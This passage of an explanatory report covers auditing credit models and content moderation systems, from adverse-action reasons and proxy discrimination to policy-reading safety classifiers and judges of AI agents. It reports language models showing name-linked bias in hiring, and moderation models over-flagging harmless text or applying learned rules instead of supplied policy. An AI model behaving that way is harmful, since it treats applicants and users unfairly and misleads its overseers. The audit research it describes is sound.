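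However, the duty doesn't single out one correct set of reasons. The CFPB's official interpretation accepts at least two ways of choosing them when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 55:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
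|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Card balances | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 30 |

The applicant loses the most points on credit history when compared with those who barely passed (20, against 12 for card balances), but on card balances when compared with all applicants (20, against 8 for credit history). Either is acceptable as the main reason, even though the model and the refusal are the same. An auditor who used one comparison would therefore wrongly report that a lender using the other had sent a false notice.

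### Testing the tools that generate reasons

Anyone can see from a points system how many points an applicant lost on each factor, but lenders need a tool such as SHAP to estimate each factor's effect in a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. The research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford evaluated such tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), testing products from seven companies and open-source methods.

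The researchers tested whether the factors a tool named really affected the model's decision. In one test, they changed the named factors and checked whether the applicant's predicted risk moved more than it did after changes to randomly chosen factors. The better tools passed this test, even on complex models. But different tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal, especially on the more complex models.

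These results are compatible. Many credit inputs overlap, such as the number of cards, the total card balance and the share of the credit limit in use. If the model relies on all three, one tool can identify the balance and another the share of the limit, and changing either will change the prediction. SHAP's results also depend on the background cases it compares an applicant with, much as the points method's results depend on the average it uses. Disagreement between two tools is therefore not evidence that a notice is false. An auditor can test the notice better by improving the fact it cites and rerunning the model. If the applicant's score barely moves, and also barely moves when the auditor improves the related facts, the notice gave the wrong reason.

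### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law comes closer to requiring that kind of check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not.

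An explanation of that kind is a counterfactual pair, and an auditor with access to the model can test it by submitting the changed data. A US lender can list true reasons without telling the applicant how much would have to change, but it must give reasons with every refusal, whereas a European customer has to ask for an explanation. European law also still forbids indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to services, so using a neutral factor with unequal effects can be illegal there even if nobody intended to discriminate.

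### Extracting rules from credit models

Researchers were extracting readable rules from credit models long before regulators took an interest. Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, trained neural networks on one German and two Benelux sets of past loans. They then extracted rules with several methods, including TREPAN. The most successful, Neurorule, gave very short rule sets:

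| Data | Rules | Accuracy on new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| German | 4 | 77% |
| Benelux 1 | 6 | 72% |
| Benelux 2 | 7 | 74% |

The rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from. One rule classed applicants as bad risks if they wanted to borrow cash for more than a year, had almost no savings and had been customers for three years at most. A credit manager can compare such a rule directly with the lending policy. Baesens and colleagues also turned the rules into decision tables, which list each combination of conditions exactly once and so make gaps and contradictions easy to find.

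The baseline for accuracy in the German data is about 70%, because 70% of the borrowers were good risks and even a rule that accepted everybody would score that much. The accuracy figures also measure how well the rules predict which borrowers are bad risks, whereas an auditor needs to know the rules' fidelity, or how closely they match the network's decisions.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) made use of the difference between these two targets in *Distill-and-Compare*. Their method suits an auditor who has a lender's scores and the borrowers' later repayments but no access to the model. It fits two readable models to the same borrowers:

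score ≈ *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

outcome ≈ *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + …

The first model imitates the lender's score and the second predicts what happened. Each *f* and *g* is a curve for one fact, such as income. Where the two curves differ by more than their margins of error, the lender's score weighs that fact more harshly or leniently than the outcomes warrant. Tan and colleagues applied this to loans from the online lender Lending Club, and to scores used in policing and criminal justice. They also devised a test for missing inputs. If both models make errors on the same borrowers in the same direction, the lender's score probably uses information that the auditor lacks.

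A gap between the curves is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of a breach. A lender may have a policy reason to be stricter than past losses suggest. Repayment records also cover only people who got a loan, so the outcome curve can be badly wrong for the kinds of applicant the lender usually refuses.

### How a permitted factor can stand in for a forbidden one

A recovered rule can match a model perfectly, mention no forbidden factor, and still reproduce much of the effect of using one. Suppose 2,000 people apply to refinance their student loans, half from group A and half from group B. The model refuses everyone who attended a college with a high default rate and accepts everyone else. If the lender had made all 2,000 loans, the results would have been:

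| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-default colleges: applicants | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, would default | 8 (4%) | 60 (10%) | 68 (8.5%) |
| Other colleges: applicants | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Of these, would default | 32 (4%) | 40 (10%) | 72 (6.0%) |

An auditor recovers the rule "refuse if the college has a high default rate" with 100% fidelity. Changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision, but the model accepts 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

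Within each group, applicants from high-default colleges default no more often than other applicants. Their higher overall default rate in the last column seems to justify considering the college, but the college predicts default only because it indicates which group an applicant probably belongs to. A model trained on these records would therefore use the college as a substitute for the group. If applicants from high-default colleges also defaulted more often within each group, the college would itself help predict default, and the lender could offer a justification for using it.

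The auditor can also make the reverse mistake. Suppose the model uses the group, perhaps inferring it from names, and refuses everyone in group B. If the auditor's data includes colleges but not groups, the best available tree is again "refuse if the college has a high default rate". This tree matches the model on 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants, or 70%, and adding a few more correlated facts, such as postcodes, could raise its fidelity much further. The auditor would then report that the model relies on colleges, when it actually breaks the law directly by using the group. Counterfactual pairs would reveal the mistake, because changing the name changes this model's decision.

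To tell whether a factor predicts repayment or only stands in for membership in a protected group, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group and whether they would have repaid, and both are hard to get. Regulation B restricts what lenders may ask about race and sex for most loans other than mortgages, so auditors usually have to estimate race and sex from names and addresses. A lender that has always refused people from high-default colleges has no repayment records for them, so the auditor could fill in the upper half of the table only if the lender made loans to some of them.

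Under the CFPB's reading of the Act, the model in this example is legal unless someone intended to exclude group B. Intent is hard to establish when training set the weights. A lender that finds the pattern and keeps the factor would probably be in a weaker position than one that never ran the test, so lenders have a reason not to run it.

### What the Earnest investigation found

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the average default rate of the applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White ones to be refused or offered worse terms. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Earnest had a legitimate justification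 for using the default rate.

Massachusetts also objected to a "knockout rule", which automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and lacked a green card. Such a rule acts before the model scores anyone, so neither a surrogate fitted to the model's scores nor a probe of its internals can reveal it. An auditor who could submit complete applications would find it by comparing two that differed only in immigration status, but would first have to think of testing that factor. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on its underwriters' discretionary decisions, and that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

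These practices were discovered because the attorney general could investigate the company from inside. A refused applicant sees only one decision and one notice, so if the notice is wrong, the applicant's best evidence about the rule is misleading.

### Language models as underwriters

Lenders can now ask a language model to assess an application directly, and the model can react to an applicant's college even if no one chose college default rates as an input. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested four models on invented applications for loans, jobs and medical care. For each loan application, the model decided whether to approve it and chose one of five interest-rate tiers, so the test could also detect applicants who got a loan at a higher interest rate. Each application had six versions that differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of White,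 Black or Hispanic men or women. The models made 7,909 decisions across the three tasks.

The study's most useful result for auditors is a correction to the arithmetic. A common way to look for bias is to take the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores and divide it by the gap between two runs of the same application. But the range of six random numbers is wider on average than the difference between two. For normally distributed noise the ratio is

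E[range of 6] ÷ E[range of 2] = 2.25,

even if the model ignores names completely. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues had found a ratio of about 2.4 and taken it for substantial bias. After the correction, that is only about 7% more than noise alone would produce.

They also used a randomisation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether the real labels produce a more consistent ordering than the shuffled ones. Four combinations of model and prompt showed such an ordering, all in hiring. The effect was small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between repeated calls, and names typical of White men scored lowest. In lending, the study found no consistent ordering by race or gender. This is weak evidence that the models are free of bias, since three of the four models came from one company and the researchers excluded six combinations using a check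 they call crude. Names suggest social class as well as race, so even a clear effect would have left the cause uncertain.

In two combinations, both with the same open-weight model, the scores varied by more than the corrected noise level, but no group consistently did better. Morla and colleagues don't rely on these results because the noise estimates were unstable. A pattern like this would still matter to a lender, because equal group averages can hide wrong decisions about individuals, as with the 22 mismatched pairs in the Bank of England researchers' mortgage study.

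Treatment can differ in the decision process as well as in approval and price. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, studied committees of language-model agents that discuss job candidates and vote. They recorded what the agents wrote privately, what they argued, and what they flagged for further investigation. Career gaps drew suspicion and sceptical enquiries but made no large difference to hiring. Cues about identity also led to unequal investigation. On the researchers' scale, the signs of unfairness in the process were 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong as those in the outcomes.

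Those ratios are less reliable than the pattern. The scale keeps only the two strongest signals in each category, so a category with more measures tends to score higher by chance. Morla and colleagues corrected much the same problem. The agents also only stated what they wanted to investigate, and nobody carried out the enquiries.

The study concerns hiring, but the same thing could happen in lending if a model requires extra payslips or bank statements from some applicants before approving them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so a lender that demanded more documents from one group because of race could break the law even if its approval rates and prices were the same for every group. An auditor can check for this with the same counterfactual pairs if the system logs each request for information as well as the final decision.

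## Content moderation: rules recovered from decisions about text

Before testing any condition in a moderation model, an auditor has to work out whether a post is a threat or a joke, and whether it uses an insult or quotes one to condemn it. These facts aren't supplied as separate inputs, and careful readers may disagree about them. In a lending model, by contrast, the applicant's income is a number that the auditor can change before rerunning the model.

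The policy is also harder to determine. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy for the social network Bluesky and 26,000 for Meta, and these are only the public texts. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe how platforms turn general rules into product policies and then into detailed guidelines for annotators. Platforms mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion, according to Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*. The public standard can therefore leave a decision about a post to discretion when the internal guidelines prescribe one. A model trained on reviewers' decisions learns the internal rules, and an auditor who has only the public text may mistake the model's use of an unpublished rule for a breach of policy.

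In the Bluesky study, researchers judged 4,000 posts using Bluesky's published labels, without the unpublished rules that its human moderators follow. Of 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but carried no label, they considered 34.6% to be violations. Bluesky's system probably missed some of these, but its internal rules may allow others. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the system caught only 12% of the violations, or about three of 27.

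Majumdar and colleagues also gave Bluesky's policy to several language models. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 labelled a post differently, two of the researchers independently chose the better label. The researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they made the same choice in 40% of cases. An auditor should treat such posts as discretionary and look for breaches elsewhere.

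### From single verdicts to a rule set

If the conditions aren't given, a program can try to find them. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, built a method with two parts. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE merges the explanations into one rule set:

1. A separate language model argues that a text is harmful, then that it is harmless, and condenses each argument into short concepts.
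2. LIME finds the words that pushed the moderation model towards each verdict.
3. A language model discards any concept that those words don't support.
4. CLoVE writes a rule that gives the verdict "because" of the concepts on its side and "despite" the concepts on the other.
5. GloVE groups similar concepts that support the same verdict. A language model proposes names for each group, and a fact-checking program picks the name that covers the most concepts. GloVE merges the concepts it covers, keeps their links to opposing concepts, and repeats the process.
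6. Each remaining concept becomes a global rule, with the opposing concepts listed after "despite".

In one example, a moderation model wrongly labelled a cook's question about cutting off fish heads as harmful. LIME linked "cut off" to the harmful label and "fish" and "cooking" to the harmless one. The resulting rule was that the question is harmful because it involves cutting off heads and distressing imagery, even though it is a genuine question about cooking.

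The word "despite" introduces considerations that failed to change the verdict, not exceptions to the rule. If the written policy exempts cooking, the fish rule suggests that the model misses the exception. GloVE applies a rule with a "despite" clause only to texts that contain at least one of the opposing concepts. Taken literally, the fish rule therefore wouldn't cover a request to cut off a person's head, which would need its own rule.

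Gajcin and colleagues applied GloVE to two moderation models, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. They compared GloVE with GELPE, a simpler method that fits a decision tree to important words. The table gives each rule set's fidelity.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
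| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both data sets consist of harmful requests, so a competent moderation model flags nearly all of them, and the rule "everything is harmful" would score about as well. On the last four data sets, which mix harmful and harmless texts, GloVE's fidelity ranges from 0.57 to 0.84, so any policy breach inferred from its rules needs to be checked on the model itself.

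The rules also fail to reproduce the model's odd behavior. When the researchers added unrelated text before and after items from OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four. A faithful description of a model should reproduce its errors, though Gajcin and colleagues count this result as robustness. The rules and the model had been about equally accurate on the original texts, so they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered ones, compared with 17% of the originals.

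### Rules that readers can't use

Gajcin et al. also tested whether people could use the rules. They showed 18 colleagues either GloVE's or GELPE's rules and asked them to predict the moderation model's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules got 60% right and those with GELPE's got 58%, which is not a significant difference. If the groups were equal in size, each gave 90 answers and their scores differed by about two answers. A study this small could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

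The researchers conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules, but part of the problem may be the rules themselves. Their fidelity on XSTest was 0.74 for one model and 0.60 for the other, so even a reader who applied them perfectly would have got only 74% or 60% of predictions right. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful than GELPE's but predicted hardly any better with them, so a high usefulness rating is poor evidence of understanding.

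A rule set that people can't use to predict verdicts is also hard to compare with a policy by reading, because both tasks require knowing which posts a phrase like "distressing imagery" covers. GloVE leaves that judgement to a language model, so the written rule is incomplete. High fidelity is of little use to a user who wants to know why a post disappeared, or to a policy team that has to approve the rules, if the rules are unclear.

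An auditor can still get some value from such rules by turning them into tests. The model may have reacted to the idea of beheading or only to the words "cut off". Asking it how to cut off the heads of tulips, and then how to remove the heads of fish, would help show which. The findings would then rest on the model's own verdicts, so nobody would need to understand the full rule set.

### Functional tests

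Auditors can also start from the behaviour they want to check, using a functional test, which is a set of short posts that all test one ability. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced functional tests for hate speech, covering 29 abilities chosen from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. The tests include varied expressions of hate and harmless posts that look similar, such as swearing that targets nobody or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The researchers found critical weaknesses in both academic and commercial models.

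The harmless posts matter because models can err in opposite directions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several small open models on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless texts. On the harmful texts alone, Llama-3.1-8B would have ranked far ahead of OLMo-2-7B, because it missed 8% of them and OLMo missed 54%. But Llama also flagged 85% of the harmless texts, compared with 10% for OLMo.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 tests in each. Native speakers checked 16,415 cases, and the researchers kept the 13,579 on which all three annotators agreed and found no fault with the wording. Models did worst on slang and also struggled with implicit hate and replies that oppose hate. Because all three annotators had to agree, these tests cover only the settled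 part of the definition.

That definition may differ from the platform's. HateCheck and its successors define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one, but the protected groups vary. Ng and colleagues, working with local experts who consulted each country's legislation, treat age as a protected category in Thailand and Vietnam but not in Indonesia. An auditor who used the Thai cases on a platform that doesn't protect age would wrongly report breaches of its policy.

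*HateModerate* (2023) avoids this by building its tests from Facebook's published hate speech policy. All the detectors it tested, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, failed to conform to parts of that policy. Google and OpenAI didn't build those two services to enforce Facebook's policy, so the failures show that Facebook couldn't have adopted them without changes. They don't show that either company broke its own rules.

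### Classifiers that read the policy

Many moderation models learn one fixed list of forbidden categories, and changing the list means retraining them. Newer models receive the policy as text together with each post, so a platform can change the rules by editing a document. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which reason about the policy before they give a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects and for platforms with too few examples to train a good classifier.

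OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. The models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them, so their accuracy on each policy could be much higher. With seven unrelated policies, for example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each would score 0.9⁷, or 48%.

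OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow to run easily on all of a platform's content. OpenAI's own similar system uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the policy-reading model examines. Posts that the smaller classifiers let through are never checked against the written policy, so an auditor needs to test the whole system. OpenAI also warns that the policy-reading model's reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. An auditor can use this reasoning, like models' descriptions of their own safety rules, to decide what to investigate.

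A model can receive a policy and still label posts by patterns it learned in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a small model, in a way meant to prevent this. They wrote policies of different strictness, then made variants of some by deleting a single definition or protected category. The same post therefore appeared in training with opposite labels, and the model could get both right only by using the policy text. On policies and posts held out from training, CoPE's F1 score was 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, while GPT-4o's was 87% for hate speech. A tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the reference labels, and people reviewed mainly the posts on which its labels conflicted, so the scores partly measure agreement with another language model.

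Later systems differ in how a platform changes the rules and what the model returns. *SingGuard* (2026) accepts a policy that is narrower or wider than its default, or a new one. *AdaGuard* (2026) returns the rules it classifies as violated, so an auditor can check those as well as the verdict. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) finds past cases that are similar enough to a new post and labels the post by a vote over their current labels. The platform changes the policy by relabelling cases, so a relabelling mistake can make the system diverge from the written policy even if that policy is clear.

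A model trained on one policy may keep applying it when given another. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta had trained on its own list of harms. Its F1 score on random Bluesky posts rose from 0.14 with that list to 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, but the general model Meta had built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

### The policy-swap test

An auditor can test whether a model follows the supplied policy by changing one clause and checking that all the decisions it affects change, and no others. If this doesn't happen, the model is probably applying a rule it learned in training. This test uses a counterfactual pair in which the post stays the same and the policy differs.

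Suppose a platform forbids abuse about religion, ethnicity or age, and then deletes "age". The auditor prepares four sets of 100 posts and runs the model under both versions. The results might be:

| Posts | Required decision, old policy | Required decision, new policy | Removed, old policy | Removed, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse about age only | Remove | Keep | 96 | 67 |
| Abuse about religion only | Remove | Remove | 97 | 96 |
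| Abuse about both | Remove | Remove | 98 | 71 |
| Harmless posts about age | Keep | Keep | 2 | 1 |

Two rates summarise this:

flip rate = (affected posts whose decision changes as required) ÷ (affected posts decided correctly at first)

spillover = (unaffected posts whose decision changes) ÷ (unaffected posts).

The flip rate is 29 ÷ 96, or 30%. The new policy doesn't justify the other 67 removals, so the model seems to have its own rule against abuse about age. The spillover is about 10%, nearly all of it from posts that attack both age and religion. The deletion appears to make the model allow any post that mentions age, even if the post breaks another clause. The auditor would have missed this second fault without the set of posts that attack both.

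Before attributing the result to the model, the auditor should measure noise, as with other counterfactual pairs, and check that no other clause, such as a general ban on harassment, still covers the affected posts. Adding a clause that is unlikely to appear in any training data, such as a ban on restaurant recommendations, also helps. If the model leaves restaurant recommendations up, it isn't following the new clause.

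A model can fail the test without breaching the current policy. If the rule it learned in training matches the present text, its decisions may all be correct until the platform edits the clause. The test also requires a model that reads the policy, so it can't be applied to a classifier with a fixed list of categories, which has no policy text to swap.

### Published results on policy changes

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the closest published version of this test in *LPG*. They took texts that violated rules in a supplied list and deleted only those rules from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although its developers had trained it to apply supplied policies.

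Li and colleagues conclude that this specialised training weakened the ability to follow a policy. When the researchers removed the whole list of rules, DynaGuard called almost everything safe, so it seems to need some rules before it flags anything, but often not the relevant one. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is less certain. That model's F1 score was only 26.9% under the full policy, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the rates exclude texts the model had called safe all along, which shouldn't count as changed verdicts.

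The deletion test has no unaffected cases, so it can't detect spillover. *Jev-Guard* (2026) includes them, in a test of a model that checks the actions of AI agents. The researchers edited five kinds of rule and wrote 30 actions whose correct verdict changed and 30 whose verdict did not. The model gives two outputs, a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and a separate safety verdict:

| Output | Affected actions correct under both versions | Unaffected actions correct |
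|---|---|---|
| Choice | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safety verdict | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the model's choice stayed at "compliant" for all six affected actions. Its safety verdict changed correctly, but was also "unsafe" for six actions that kept data for 14 days, which both versions of the policy allowed. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on which output the auditor reads, and the right output to test is the one the platform acts on.

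Images pose the same difficulty. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that larger models adapt better to a changed policy but still make mistakes, especially with rules that depend on fine details, such as those on regulated goods or private information.

### Verdicts that change with the wording alone

A model that reads the policy can also react to changes that leave the policy's meaning intact. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. The researchers restructured the policy's sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning, including the scope and the exceptions. The researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that differed between identical runs from the share that changed after a rewrite. For comparison,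 they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

| Model | Differences between identical runs | Extra changes, all same-meaning rewrites | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Changes, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
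| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on most of the smaller models. The highest single figure was 10.4%, for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed, although the paper's summary gives 9.1% as the maximum. In every model, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the rewrites did, which doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes.

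Almost all the changes towards leniency went in the right direction, but the models may not have changed the right verdicts. Weng and colleagues drew half their main sample from cases that human annotators labelled differently under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 cases in this test had the same split, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141 and Claude Haiku 64, so DeepSeek would have changed at least 41 too many and Claude Haiku would have missed at least 36.

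GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changes occurred on clear cases after same-meaning rewrites. Because rewrites didn't make changes more frequent overall, those changes are more likely to be ordinary noise than responses to the wording. The result suggests that stronger models may largely overcome sensitivity to wording, but evidence from one model and short policies can't establish this for the long standards that platforms use.

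The order of the rules can also affect a model's verdicts. When Li and colleagues shuffled the list without changing any rule, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts across the orderings 80% of the time, or 89% when it reasoned first. Some of the inconsistency may come from random variation between identical calls rather than from the order.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that supplying rules in a prompt isn't stable enough on its own and needs thorough evaluation. In an audit, the exact prompt is part of the system under test, including the order of the clauses and the position of the exceptions. If a platform moves its exceptions to the top to make the policy easier to read, it should rerun its tests as if it had changed the rules.
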